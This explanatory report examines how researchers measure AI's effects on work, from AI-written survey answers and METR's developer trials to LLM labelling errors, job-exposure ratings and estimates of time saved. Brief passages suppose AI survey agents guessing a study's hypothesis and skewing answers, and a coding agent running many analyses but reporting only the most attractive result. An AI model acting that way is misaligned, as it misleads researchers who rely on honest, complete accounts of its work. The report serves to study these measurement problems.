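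A study funded by Prolific found even less AI. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and around 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Prolific built the detector and has not let outside researchers test it. Westwood, who turned down an invitation to join the study, pointed to the company's financial stake. Both studies found Mechanical Turk to be the worst platform, but neither establishes what produced the flagged answers there. In the Prolific study, those answers were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas chatbots given the same survey did better than people. Many of the flagged answers may therefore come from the simple scripted bots that have troubled the platform for years.

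Help with written answers is more common than full automation, and harder to define. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, recorded keystrokes and pasting in a survey of 250 Americans in the summer of 2025. They suspected AI help in under 10% of respondents on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm any single case, or tell whether a model had invented an answer or only tidied it up. Asking respondents not to use AI brought suspected use to zero in a group of 50 on Prolific, but Rilla and colleagues cite an experiment in which up to 24% of workers used a model after being asked not to. Blocking copy and paste reduced AI use on Mechanical Turk, but the answers got worse.

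AI-written survey answers will probably get harder to detect. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) tested text detectors on AI answers to three real surveys. The detectors easily caught plain copying but did little better than chance against agents that kept up a consistent persona throughout. Combining several behavioural traces improved detection, although a targeted prompt can remove any one of them.

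When a survey is shared through a public link, no platform screens the respondents. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey about foot care that launched in September 2025. The researchers expected about 60 responses and had 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and they suspected that AI had written most of the responses. Twenty extra responses would have been harder to notice than a jump that large.

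The damage to an average depends on two things:

error in the average = share of AI answers × (average AI answer − average human answer)

If one in ten survey respondents is an AI agent that claims to save six hours a week with AI, and the human respondents save two hours on average, the survey average will be 2.4 hours, however large the sample. In a survey experiment, agents that guess the hypothesis and answer accordingly will exaggerate the effect, and agents that give the same answer whatever they are shown will make it look smaller.

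AI-generated answers are especially likely to bias surveys about AI, because people who let AI answer for them are unlikely to have typical views of it. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Those who failed the detection tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 among those who passed. The average on Mechanical Turk was 2.33, but it fell to 1.22 once the researchers removed the suspect responses, closer to the 0.86 average among people tested in person.

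Removing suspect responses can introduce bias. Some come from real people who use AI heavily, even to answer surveys, so a study of how many workers use AI will undercount them if it drops their responses. The safest practice is to report the result with and without the flagged answers. If both versions support the same conclusion, AI answers are not a reason to reject it.

### Measured time and believed time

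Real people who write their own answers can still be wrong about what AI did for them. The clearest evidence comes from METR's first trial with programmers, which ran from February to June 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

They recruited 16 developers who worked on large, mature open-source projects and knew them well, with five years' experience of their project on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed for that task. Developers who could use AI mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour and compared the times:

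change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The developers defined each task before the coin was flipped, which protects the comparison. Earlier field studies counted lines of code or submitted changes, and AI can raise both without getting more work done, for example by writing longer code. Here the developers could not split a task into several smaller ones after the flip to look more productive.

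The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. On raw averages, tasks took 34% longer with AI. But the developers' forecasts showed that the tasks with AI allowed were, by chance, slightly longer to begin with. After adjusting for this, Becker and colleagues estimated that AI made tasks take 19% longer, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%.

The developers believed that AI had made them faster. Before the trial they forecast that it would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers 38%. A study that relied on exit interviews would have reported a sizeable time saving, even though the tools slowed these developers down.

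The developers could judge their work fairly well in general, and their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6. But to say how much time AI saved, a developer has to know how long the same task would have taken without it, which nobody observes. The trial also relied on self-reports, but only of how long a finished task had taken, and screen recordings gave a check on those. Readers should therefore distinguish reports of how long a task took from estimates of how long it would have taken without AI.

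The recordings also show that, with AI allowed, developers spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor.

The 19% figure comes from experts using early-2025 tools on code they knew well, so it is weak evidence of how newer agents affect programmers. The gap between what programmers believe about their speed and what is measured is more likely to last, because better tools do not make it easier to see how the same work would have gone without them.

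### Tasks that developers kept out of the trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025 to see what newer tools had changed. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why it did not give a clear answer. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks:

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
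|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 of the same developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so chance alone could explain either gain. The bigger worry is that 30% to 50% of the developers admitted holding back tasks from the trial. One described avoiding work that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

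For example, a developer might have ten tasks. Nine take two hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours by hand but two with AI. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, or by 47%. If the developer leaves the tenth task out of the trial, the measured effect is zero.

A growing share of developers stayed out of the study because they refused to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so they gave up less money by refusing. Other developers submitted tasks but did not finish some of those that the coin flip assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the longest ones, the remaining no-AI tasks look quicker than they should, which again makes AI look less useful. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true gain.

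Other problems in the trial could have biased the results, but it is unclear in which direction. Developers who ran an agent often worked on something else while they waited, and found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. Some wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other. METR judged these problems less severe, but they are a reason to keep the word "probable".

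METR published the data, so other people could test the explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speed-up overall and 12% on the tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This fits METR's account, because developers would be most likely to hold back tasks of that kind. But if the withheld tasks also gained only 12%, the true average is between 6% and 12%. It could be much higher only if the withheld tasks were quite unlike the submitted ones, such as the 20-hour job that AI does in two, and the trial cannot show how common those are.

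The sign of these numbers is worth checking when another source cites them. METR reports a "speedup of -18%" for the returning developers, meaning that tasks took 18% less time. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes this estimate as "essentially unchanged" from the first trial, apparently because 19 and 18 look alike without their signs. The estimate actually moved by 37 percentage points, from 19% more time to 18% less.

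### Why speed and value differ

The developer might not have done the 20-hour task at all without AI. If so, AI made the task worth doing by cutting it to two hours, and the 18-hour difference is not time saved.

METR tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. It asked them how much faster AI made their tasks and, in three different ways, how much more valuable AI made their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed, while the medians for the three value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

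AI can speed up work by much more than it increases the value of what is produced. Suppose a researcher spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on ordinary work that AI does not speed up, and the other four using AI to build a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. The same output would have taken 156 hours without AI, so the week was 3.9 times as fast. But if the website is worth no more than four hours of ordinary work, the week produced no extra value.

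Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, treats its estimates of the time saved by AI coding as an upper bound, since engineers without AI would build less or build differently. The same applies to the time savings factors that METR calculated from transcripts. In principle, the value AI adds can exceed the speedup when AI makes possible something important that nobody could have done before, but METR expects it to be less than the speedup more often.

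Asking people about the value of their work does not remove self-report error. The median respondent estimated in retrospect that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR notes that this roughly matches how much developers in its first trial believed AI was speeding them up at the time, although their measured times were longer with AI. The survey covered different people doing different work, so its estimate need not be wrong in the same way, but agreement with other self-reports is not evidence that it is right.

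METR also examined the seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect the public output of two, and was confident that both had overstated the change. Two others made claims that did not fit what METR knew of agents' abilities, one seemed to be getting a lot of work out of agents, and two gave too little information to judge. METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group. Knowing about the first trial may have made them better calibrated, or it may have led them to overcorrect.

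Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those with strong views on AI may have been more willing to answer. The survey used a model only to guess respondents' salaries from their employer and location. Errors in those guesses would affect the finding that the median respondent would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month, but not the 1.4 to 2 times figure, which comes directly from respondents' answers.

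Subtracting the 40 or so points by which the developers overestimated AI's help would not reliably correct such surveys. That gap was measured among 16 developers, and METR knows of no other study that collected both beliefs and experimental measurements from the same people on the same scale. A self-reported gain is weak evidence of how much more people produce with AI, but it does indicate what they believe, which matters for predicting whether they will keep using it.

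### When the control group uses AI

Even if everyone agrees to take part, a trial can also lose its comparison when people in the control group use AI. In the imaginary trial of an AI maths tutor, if 40% of the control pupils secretly get the same help from a chatbot, a true gain of 0.30 standard deviations (SD) is measured as 0.18 SD.

Pupils in the tutor group may also fail to use the tutor. If all AI use has the same effect, both problems fit into one formula:

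measured effect = true effect × (share using AI in the tutor group − share using AI in the control group)

If a fifth of the tutor group never logs in, the measured effect drops to 0.30 × (0.80 − 0.40) = 0.12, which is 40% of the true effect.

Researchers who know the two shares can reverse the calculation. Dividing 0.18 by 0.60 gives back 0.30, but it also widens the uncertainty. With 600 pupils, the measured effect has a standard error of about 0.08 and a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.34. The corrected effect has an interval from 0.03 to 0.57. To regain the lost precision, the trial would need about 2.8 times as many pupils.

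The correction is accurate only if the figure for secret use is accurate. If only half of the pupils who used a chatbot admit it, the researchers will divide by 0.80 instead of 0.60 and report 0.23. Login records show which pupils used the tutor, but not which pupils used a chatbot on their own phones.

Contamination, where control pupils use AI themselves, can also make AI look more effective than it is. If a chatbot simply gives pupils the answers, they may learn less than they would have alone. Suppose 40% of control pupils use one and it lowers their scores by 0.10 SD. The control average then falls by 0.04 SD, and a tutor that adds 0.30 SD appears to add 0.34 SD. Readers therefore need to know how many control pupils used AI and what they used it for.

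Forbidden AI use was a minor problem in METR's first trial. Becker and colleagues found three cases in 54 screen recordings. If developers broke the rule at that rate throughout, and AI slowed them just as much when they did, the true slowdown would be about 20% instead of the measured 19%. Developers in the no-AI condition could also still use search engines, some of which run on AI.

Secret use and open refusal both arise because people increasingly dislike working without AI. Each possible remedy has a drawback. Higher pay would bring back some of the reluctant developers but make the trial more expensive. Assigning each developer to AI or no AI for the whole trial would remove the reason to withhold individual tasks, but METR expects even more people would then refuse to join. Giving everyone the same task would prevent selective submission, but researchers would then be studying work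 that the developers did not choose.

METR's latest trial avoids a no-AI group. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, describes a pilot in which participants were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. All participants had eight hours of active work to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

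Nobody could hold back a task, and nobody had to give up AI. The result doesn't depend on what participants believed about their own speed. But 1.8 is the advantage of one model over another on a single task with a clear numerical score. Fable 5 would make people about 3.6 times as fast as they would be without AI if Opus 4.6 had already doubled their speed on this task, but 1.8 times as fast if Opus 4.6 had not helped at all. Researchers could compare each new model with the one before it and multiply the results, but the first comparison would still need people who work without AI.

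## Checking measurements made by an AI model

Many studies of AI's effects use AI models to label what people wrote, rate how much of a job AI could do, or estimate how long work would have taken without AI. The labels are much easier to check than the time estimates, because a person can reread a comment to see whether its label is right but can't observe how long a finished task would have taken without AI.

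### Labelling text

Suppose researchers ask whether people who use AI at work worry more about losing their jobs than people who don't. They collect 1,000 written comments from each group and have a model mark those that express this worry. In truth, 30% of the comments do so in both groups. The model catches 90% of these in both groups, but it also marks some comments that express no worry: 10% of them among non-users and 20% among users, perhaps because users mention AI more often. The rate it reports is:

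reported rate = true rate × share of real cases caught + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

This gives 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.10, or 34%, for non-users and 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.20, or 41%, for users. The 95% interval for the seven-point gap runs from about 3 to 11 points, so the researchers would report a statistically significant difference that does not exist. With only 100 comments in each group, the interval would have included zero, so the larger sample makes the false result look more certain.

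The model labels 86.5% of the comments correctly, so its overall accuracy gives little sign of the problem. Even researchers who know that it makes mistakes can correct for them wrongly. If they use the average false-positive rate, 15%, for both groups, their corrected rates are 25% and 35%, a wider gap than before the correction. They need a separate error rate for each group.

*Large Language Model Hacking* tested how often labelling errors change a study's conclusion. "LLM hacking" means reaching a wrong conclusion because of the choice of model or prompt, by accident or on purpose. The test covered 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as judging whether a sentence from a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen models labelled texts that people had already labelled, using several wordings of each prompt, and produced 13 million labels.

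The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They ran each test with the human labels and again with each set of model labels, and treated the human result as the truth:

| Labeller | False differences found | Real differences missed | Real differences reversed | Overall risk of a wrong conclusion |
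|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (smallest Llama) | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. Larger models did better mainly because they missed fewer real differences. GPT-4o found false differences about as often as the smallest Llama model.

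A strict definition of error accounts for part of the 31% to 50% error rates. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the model labels give 0.06, the two estimates are nearly the same, but the model's result counts as a wrong conclusion because the p-values fall on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 threshold. False positives were most common, at close to 70%, when the human result was near that threshold, but errors were also common well away from it. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was off by about 40% on average.

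These percentages describe GPT-4o and open models of a similar age, so readers should not apply them to the models of late 2026. Newer models can label very accurately, as GPT-6 Astra did in the trial by Li and colleagues. Fewer mistakes leave less room for wrong conclusions, so current models probably do better, but accuracy alone cannot show by how much. *Benchmark Illusion* demonstrates this with a simulated drug study, in which three imaginary labellers read 10,000 patient records for signs of a side effect:

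| Simulated labeller | Accuracy | Estimated effect of the drug (true value 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Makes mistakes at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses more side effects in treated patients | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses more side effects in untreated patients | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate labeller came closest to the truth, because its mistakes did not depend on who had taken the drug.

Research from 2026 still finds mistakes that depend on the question under study. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), LLM labels of online discussions made it look as if addressing someone as "you" makes a conversation escalate. The bias appeared on every forum in the study, but not in conversations with chatbots. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) describes models that label content too leniently, which can make a platform look safer than it is. It also describes models that label political opinions as too neutral,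 which can make the public look less divided than it is. Because models err in different directions, a team that switches models halfway through a project could reverse its conclusion without changing its analysis.

Marking a test is also a form of labelling. *Benchmark Illusion* revisited a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 American pupils in their first two years of school. Human graders' scores for the pupils' essays gave an effect of 0.44 standard deviations, while eight AI models' scores for the same essays gave effects from 0.19 to 0.35. The benefit was significant with all eight models, but their scores would make the programme look less effective in a comparison with other programmes.

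Random mistakes could explain part of the shortfall, because they spread scores out and so shrink an effect measured in standard deviations. If a model's scores were the human scores plus random noise, a correlation of 0.73 would shrink an effect of 0.44 to about 0.32, and a correlation of 0.65 would shrink it to about 0.29. But the model with a correlation of 0.65 gave the largest effect of the eight, 0.35, and the model with the highest correlation, 0.73, gave a smaller one. Noise alone therefore probably does not explain the differences, and a high correlation with human graders does not guarantee the right effect. Averaging the eight models would not recover 0.44, because all eight gave smaller effects.

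A dishonest researcher can also choose the model and prompt that give the result they want. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses where no difference existed. When the choice was restricted to the seven best models, the figure was still 70%. A published study can look careful and still report only the combination that gave the desired result, so a reader should look for a plan that fixed the model and prompt in advance, or for results from every combination the researchers tried.

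### Correcting labels with human-checked cases

The remedy is a validation sample: people label a random selection of the cases, and the researchers use the differences to correct the model's results. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) summarises two versions of this, prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning. For a simple rate, prediction-powered inference works like this:

corrected rate = model's rate for all cases + average of (human label − model label) in the validation sample

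Suppose the researchers who studied worry about job loss have people read 200 random comments from each group. On average, the human rate in the sample will be 4 points below the model's rate for non-users and 11 points below it for users. Subtracting these differences from 34% and 41% gives 30% for both. The correction does not require anyone to know why the model made its mistakes. In a typical sample, the estimated gap between the groups would be:

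| Method | Estimated gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels for all 2,000 comments | 7 points | 2.8 to 11.2 |
| 400 human labels only | 0 points | −9.0 to 9.0 |
| Model labels corrected with the 400 human labels | 0 points | −7.5 to 7.5 |

The model's labels give the narrowest interval, but it is centered on the wrong value. The corrected interval is wider because the researchers have to estimate the model's errors from a small sample. It is still narrower than the interval from the 200 human labels per group alone, and about as narrow as 290 human labels per group would give. With a more accurate model that was right 98% of the time, the corrected interval would be about as narrow as one from 720 human labels per group.

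*Beyond Hard Labels* adds that researchers can gain precision by keeping the probabilities a model gives for each label. A comment that the model rates 55% likely to express worry carries less information than one it rates 99% likely, and recording both as "yes" discards that difference.

*Large Language Model Hacking* tested 21 ways of combining human and model labels, with mixed results. Simply replacing some of the model's labels with human ones still produced false differences 30% to 38% of the time. With as few as 100 human labels, one correction method brought this down to the usual 5%, but corrections also increased, by up to 60 percentage points, the share of real differences that were missed. The lowest overall risk, about 20%, came from using 1,000 human labels and no model labels. The models in that test were often poor labellers, so the calculation above suggests that corrections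 should work better with stronger ones. But a team that can collect 1,000 human labels should check whether the model adds anything.

The correction also depends on how researchers choose the cases to check. They can check more of the difficult ones only if they record each case's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly. *"You" Is Not Toxic* recommends a sample that covers the groups or conditions the study compares. If researchers keep checking cases until the result suits them, the usual confidence intervals are no longer valid. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) offers a method that allows early stopping. It also warns that different LLMs often make the same mistakes, so a second model is a poor substitute for a human check.

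Human labels also contain mistakes, and the correction pulls the result towards the labels people gave the validation sample. That is usually good enough for a comment about job loss, but it is a bigger problem when people have to guess the answer too.

### Rating jobs for exposure to AI

Most exposure estimates start from O*NET, a database in which the US Department of Labor lists the tasks of about 900 occupations. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) explains how a team led by OpenAI made the most cited ratings, which apply to the models of early 2023. Human raters and GPT-4 judged whether an LLM would cut the time a task takes by at least half without lowering quality. A task scores 1 if the LLM alone would be enough, 0.5 if the LLM would need other software built around it, and 0 otherwise. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank and Javadian Sabet, 2026) explains that an occupation's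 exposure is the average score of its tasks.

If four of a payroll clerk's ten tasks score 1, two score 0.5 and four score 0, the clerk's exposure is 0.5. This doesn't mean that AI would save half of the clerk's time. Some tasks take much longer than others, and a task on which AI saves 45% of the time scores 0, while savings of 50% and 90% both score 1.

The ratings also depend heavily on the model that makes them. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave the same instructions and tasks to three newer models and found that average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, exposure ranged from 14% to 51% of an average job's tasks, and the share of occupations at high risk ranged from 3% to 51%. The county-level estimate of AI's effect on the labour market also changed from significantly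 negative to slightly positive, depending on the model.

Summaries of this research also need checking. Yin's article for IZA World of Labor, *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*, gives the 14% and 51% as shares of occupations. The university's summary gives them as shares of tasks, which fits the paper better because the paper reports a 3.6-fold gap in average exposure.

Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, asked nine models to rate how exposed the tasks in British jobs are to AI. The share of jobs that scored above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model. But the models largely agreed on which jobs were more exposed than others, with rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.92. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) also found strong agreement on rankings among three recent models. But Yin told the university that the rankings in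 her study barely correlate. The difference may arise because Henseke and colleagues let models spread their answer over several exposure levels and rated broad groups of occupations, which would smooth out many disagreements. On the present evidence, an occupation's rank is more trustworthy than its score, but one model's ranking isn't reliable enough to use alone.

Henseke and colleagues also checked which findings held when they changed the model. After 2022, pay in more exposed British occupations fell by about 2% relative to less exposed ones. This held under all nine models, but the decline had begun before ChatGPT, and the result does not show that AI caused it. Online job adverts also fell in more exposed occupations under all nine models. But after the researchers accounted for how easily people could do each job from home, they found a significant increase under seven models and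 a small decrease under two. A reader can therefore have some confidence in the pay trend but very little in the result for job adverts.

Using many models does not remove every error. Henseke and colleagues divide a rating into parts:

rating = true exposure + error common to all models + the model's own bias + random variation

Averaging across nine models reduces random variation and each model's own bias, but not errors the models share, such as a tendency to exaggerate how well LLMs handle negotiation.

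Yin and colleagues make a more basic objection, that using a technology to measure its own reach is circular. Circularity is a good reason to look for outside evidence, but it does not by itself make a model's rating of an AI task wrong or too high. The main difficulty is that human ratings, the obvious check, are also opinions. In the original OpenAI-led work, GPT-4 and human raters agreed on 66% of work activities, and nobody knew who was right about the rest.

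A close match with records of actual AI use supports a set of ratings but doesn't prove them right. In *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), the OpenAI-led ratings had a correlation of 0.64 with how much people used Claude for each occupation's tasks. Ratings that considered each task's context did slightly better, at 0.69. But people who use a chatbot are not typical workers, and Yin and Ogut (2026) show in *Who Uses AI?* that exposure measures based on usage logs also reflect who the platform's customers are. When they changed only the source of the logs, the estimated change in employment after ChatGPT varied by a factor of 1.9, and a single company's consumer and business products gave estimates with opposite signs.

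Ratings can also measure something narrower than their users assume. In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2026) had eight models rate how exposed 2.7 million tasks from British Civil Service job adverts were to AI. Weighted by salary, the exposure came to £7.5 billion, about 36% of the salary bill. They state that this figure represents the work AI could technically do, not the money the government would save.

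### The Tony Blair Institute's report

In July 2024, the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, published one of the best-known studies to use a model's ratings. *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* estimated that AI could partly automate more than 40% of British public-sector workers' tasks and save a fifth of their time. After leaving out professions with severe staff shortages, the institute put the saving at a sixth of working time, or £41 billion a year in wages. Subtracting running costs of about £4 billion left an estimated net gain of £37 billion a year.

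GPT-4 supplied the ratings behind these figures. It first sorted 19,281 O*NET tasks by features that the institute considered important for automation. It then received each task again with this first assessment, and estimated what kind of AI tool could do the task, how much time the tool would save and whether it would be worth the cost. The institute had decided that having experts judge so many tasks was impractical.

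Critics attacked the reliance on GPT-4. In 404 Media's *AI Finds That AI Is Great In New Garbage Research*, the linguist Emily Bender compared the method to writing down the answers of a Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy. Bender argued that asking GPT-4 twice in different ways cannot turn its output into evidence. This is right about the second round of questions, because any misjudgement GPT-4 made about a task in the first round carried over into the second.

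In a statement printed in PC Gamer's *AI predicts that AI job automation is beneficial* (2024), the institute replied that it "did not simply ask ChatGPT for the results". It said it had refined its instructions on about 200 tasks, comparing GPT-4's output with expert assessments and published studies, before applying them to the full list. It also pointed out that Blair had told the launch audience that such figures are not definitively precise.

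The reply answers the charge that nobody checked anything. But the institute adjusted its instructions until the results on the 200 tasks looked right, so agreement on those tasks would overstate how well GPT-4 did on the other 19,000. A fair test needs a random sample of those other tasks. The statement also omits how often GPT-4 and the experts agreed. If they had agreed on 80% of 200 tasks sampled this way, readers would have known the true rate of agreement to within about 6 percentage points.

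The Tony Blair Institute defended the general approach by calling ChatGPT a form of "the wisdom of the crowd", since it learned from what many people wrote. But crowds estimate well only when their members' errors differ, and GPT-4's answers all come from one system.

Dallas Card, a researcher who works on language data, makes a different criticism in *Credible Estimates and Open Science*. Card faults the institute for including no human ratings and too little detail for anyone to repeat the work, but doubts that experts would have done much better. Software alone clearly cannot put new tumblers into a lock, but it is much harder to say what it would mean for AI to do a task such as compiling environmental data for a landscaping plan, because people already use software for it and better tools would change the task.

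Card's point matters more to readers because it applies equally to reports that use experts. The two headline figures, 40% of tasks and a fifth of working time, are also levels, and later studies found that models disagree most about levels. The estimated net gain of £37 billion depends directly on these figures. If AI saved half as much time as GPT-4 estimated and running costs stayed the same, the gain would fall to about £16.5 billion. The report is reasonable evidence that AI could help with a lot of public-sector work, but weak evidence of how much money it would save.

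### Estimating time saved

Usage logs seem more reliable than ratings of imagined work because they record tasks people actually did. But the time those tasks would have taken without AI is still an estimate.

For Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimated how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took the person with AI. On average, Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes without AI and that AI cut the time by about 80%. Anthropic also extrapolated from these estimates to national productivity growth, which requires many further assumptions.

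In one of two checks on Claude's estimates, Anthropic changed the wording of the prompt, for example from an "employee with appropriate skills" to a "skilled professional", and compared the answers for 1,800 conversations. The answers agreed closely, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93. This shows that the estimates are stable, but they could still be consistently too high or too low.

The more informative check used 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times. Claude saw only the title and description of each task. On a logarithmic scale, its estimates correlated at 0.46 with the recorded times, compared with 0.67 for the developers' own estimates. The gap was smaller when Anthropic compared only the order of the tasks from shortest to longest, with correlations of 0.44 for Claude and 0.50 for the developers. Claude overestimated short tasks, underestimated long ones, and overestimated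 more often overall.

A correlation shows whether Claude can tell long tasks from short ones, not whether its estimates are right on average. If Claude doubled every estimate, the correlation would stay the same and the time savings factor would double. The software check also did not test Claude's estimates of how long people had spent with AI. Those leave out any work after the chat, such as checking facts or rewriting a draft, as Anthropic itself points out. Modest errors in the two times can add up:

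| Assumption | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's estimates are right | 90 | 18 | 80% |
| The task would really have taken an hour | 60 | 18 | 70% |
| The person spent another 18 minutes checking the output | 90 | 36 | 60% |
| Both | 60 | 36 | 40% |

Anthropic notes that randomised trials have mostly found smaller time savings, including 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and in some cases a loss of time. Those trials used older models, so some of the difference may reflect real progress. Leaving out checking time would raise Anthropic's figure in any case. Its estimates are more useful for comparing kinds of work. Claude put the saving at about 95% for compiling information from reports and 20% for checking diagnostic images, and a difference that large could remain even if the estimates were quite inaccurate.

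METR applied the same ratio to its own staff. It collected 5,305 transcripts from January 2026 of seven technical staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. GPT-4o shortened the transcripts, and GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same successful results. METR told GPT-5 to leave out failed and abandoned work and time spent setting up agents. The ratios for individual staff ranged from about 1.5 to 13.

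To measure time with AI, METR counted the ten-minute periods in which a person had typed at least one message. This method counts a message that took a few seconds as ten minutes, and it misses half an hour spent reading code without sending a message. These errors shift the factor in opposite directions, and they probably differ from person to person.

METR compared GPT-5's time estimates with 34 human ones. Four staff members estimated times for 26 of their own transcripts, and one estimated eight more from the finished work. GPT-5's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the human ones, and the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.83, higher than in Anthropic's test on software tasks. But GPT-5's estimate was the longer one in most of the 34 cases. METR suggests several reasons. GPT-5 tended to count a task as successful if the user just left. It processed each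 transcript separately, so it could count the same work twice when someone restarted a task in a new one. And staff usually do work they specialise in, which they finish faster than a typical engineer would.

For these reasons METR calls its factors a soft upper bound on how much more productive AI made its staff. It also gives reasons that would apply even if GPT-5's estimates were perfect. People use AI for the tasks where they expect it to help most, and they spend part of the day on other things. Someone who works four hours with a factor of 4 and spends four hours in meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in eight, so the factor for the whole day is 2.5. People also take on extra work because AI makes it easier. Of the eight pieces of finished work that METR's staff member assessed, the equivalent of 3.5 would not have been done without AI, and these made up about 47% of the estimated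 time.

These adjustments can shrink a large factor. Suppose a programmer spends four hours with an agent on work that GPT-5 estimates would have taken 20 hours without it, a factor of 5. If GPT-5's estimate is 50% too high, the factor falls to 3.3. If 47% of the work would not have been worth doing without AI and is counted as worthless, the factor falls to about 1.8. If the programmer also spends four hours in meetings, which AI doesn't speed up, the factor for the whole day is about 1.4. The true factor would be higher if the extra work had some value.

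The bound is "soft" because some errors could make it too low. A person might gain more from AI in work that the transcripts do not cover, such as writing, though METR doubts that this applied to its staff. The person with the highest factor ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. Running several agents may increase the value of the work or only the amount.

A validation sample cannot correct estimates of time saved in the way it corrects labels, because the human estimates in it are also guesses about how long the work would have taken without AI. In METR's first trial, developers believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. If METR's staff made the same mistake here, their estimates of the time needed without AI were too long, and GPT-5's were usually even longer. METR suggests a better test would be to calculate the time-savings factor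 for people in a randomised trial and compare it with the difference the trial measured.

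## Checking statistical analysis done by an AI agent

Researchers increasingly use coding agents such as Claude Code to analyze their data. According to a survey cited in *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026), about 20% of quantitative social scientists and 39% of economists regularly used them in early 2026. Even if an agent runs every regression correctly, its results can be misleading if it runs a hundred regressions and reports only the most attractive one.

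### How many analyses one dataset allows

Suppose the team behind the imaginary trial of an AI maths tutor gives an agent the finished data and asks whether the tutor worked. The agent has to decide which pupils to include, which outcome to use (such as the total mark or only the algebra questions), which background factors to adjust for and which statistical model to fit. With five possible samples, four outcomes, four sets of background factors and three models, there are 240 possible analyses, and the team could defend many of them in a published paper.

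If the tutor does nothing, each analysis still has a 5% chance of a p-value below the usual 0.05 threshold. For independent analyses:

chance of at least one false positive = 1 − 0.95^(number of analyses)

If there is no real effect, the chance of at least one result significant at the 5% level is 64% for 20 independent analyses and 95% for 60. Analyses of the same data overlap, so 240 of them behave like a much smaller number of independent ones, but the chance is still far above 5%. Selecting the largest estimate also inflates the effect size. With 600 pupils and a standard error of 0.08 standard deviations, the largest of 20 independent estimates of a zero effect would average about 0.15 standard deviations.

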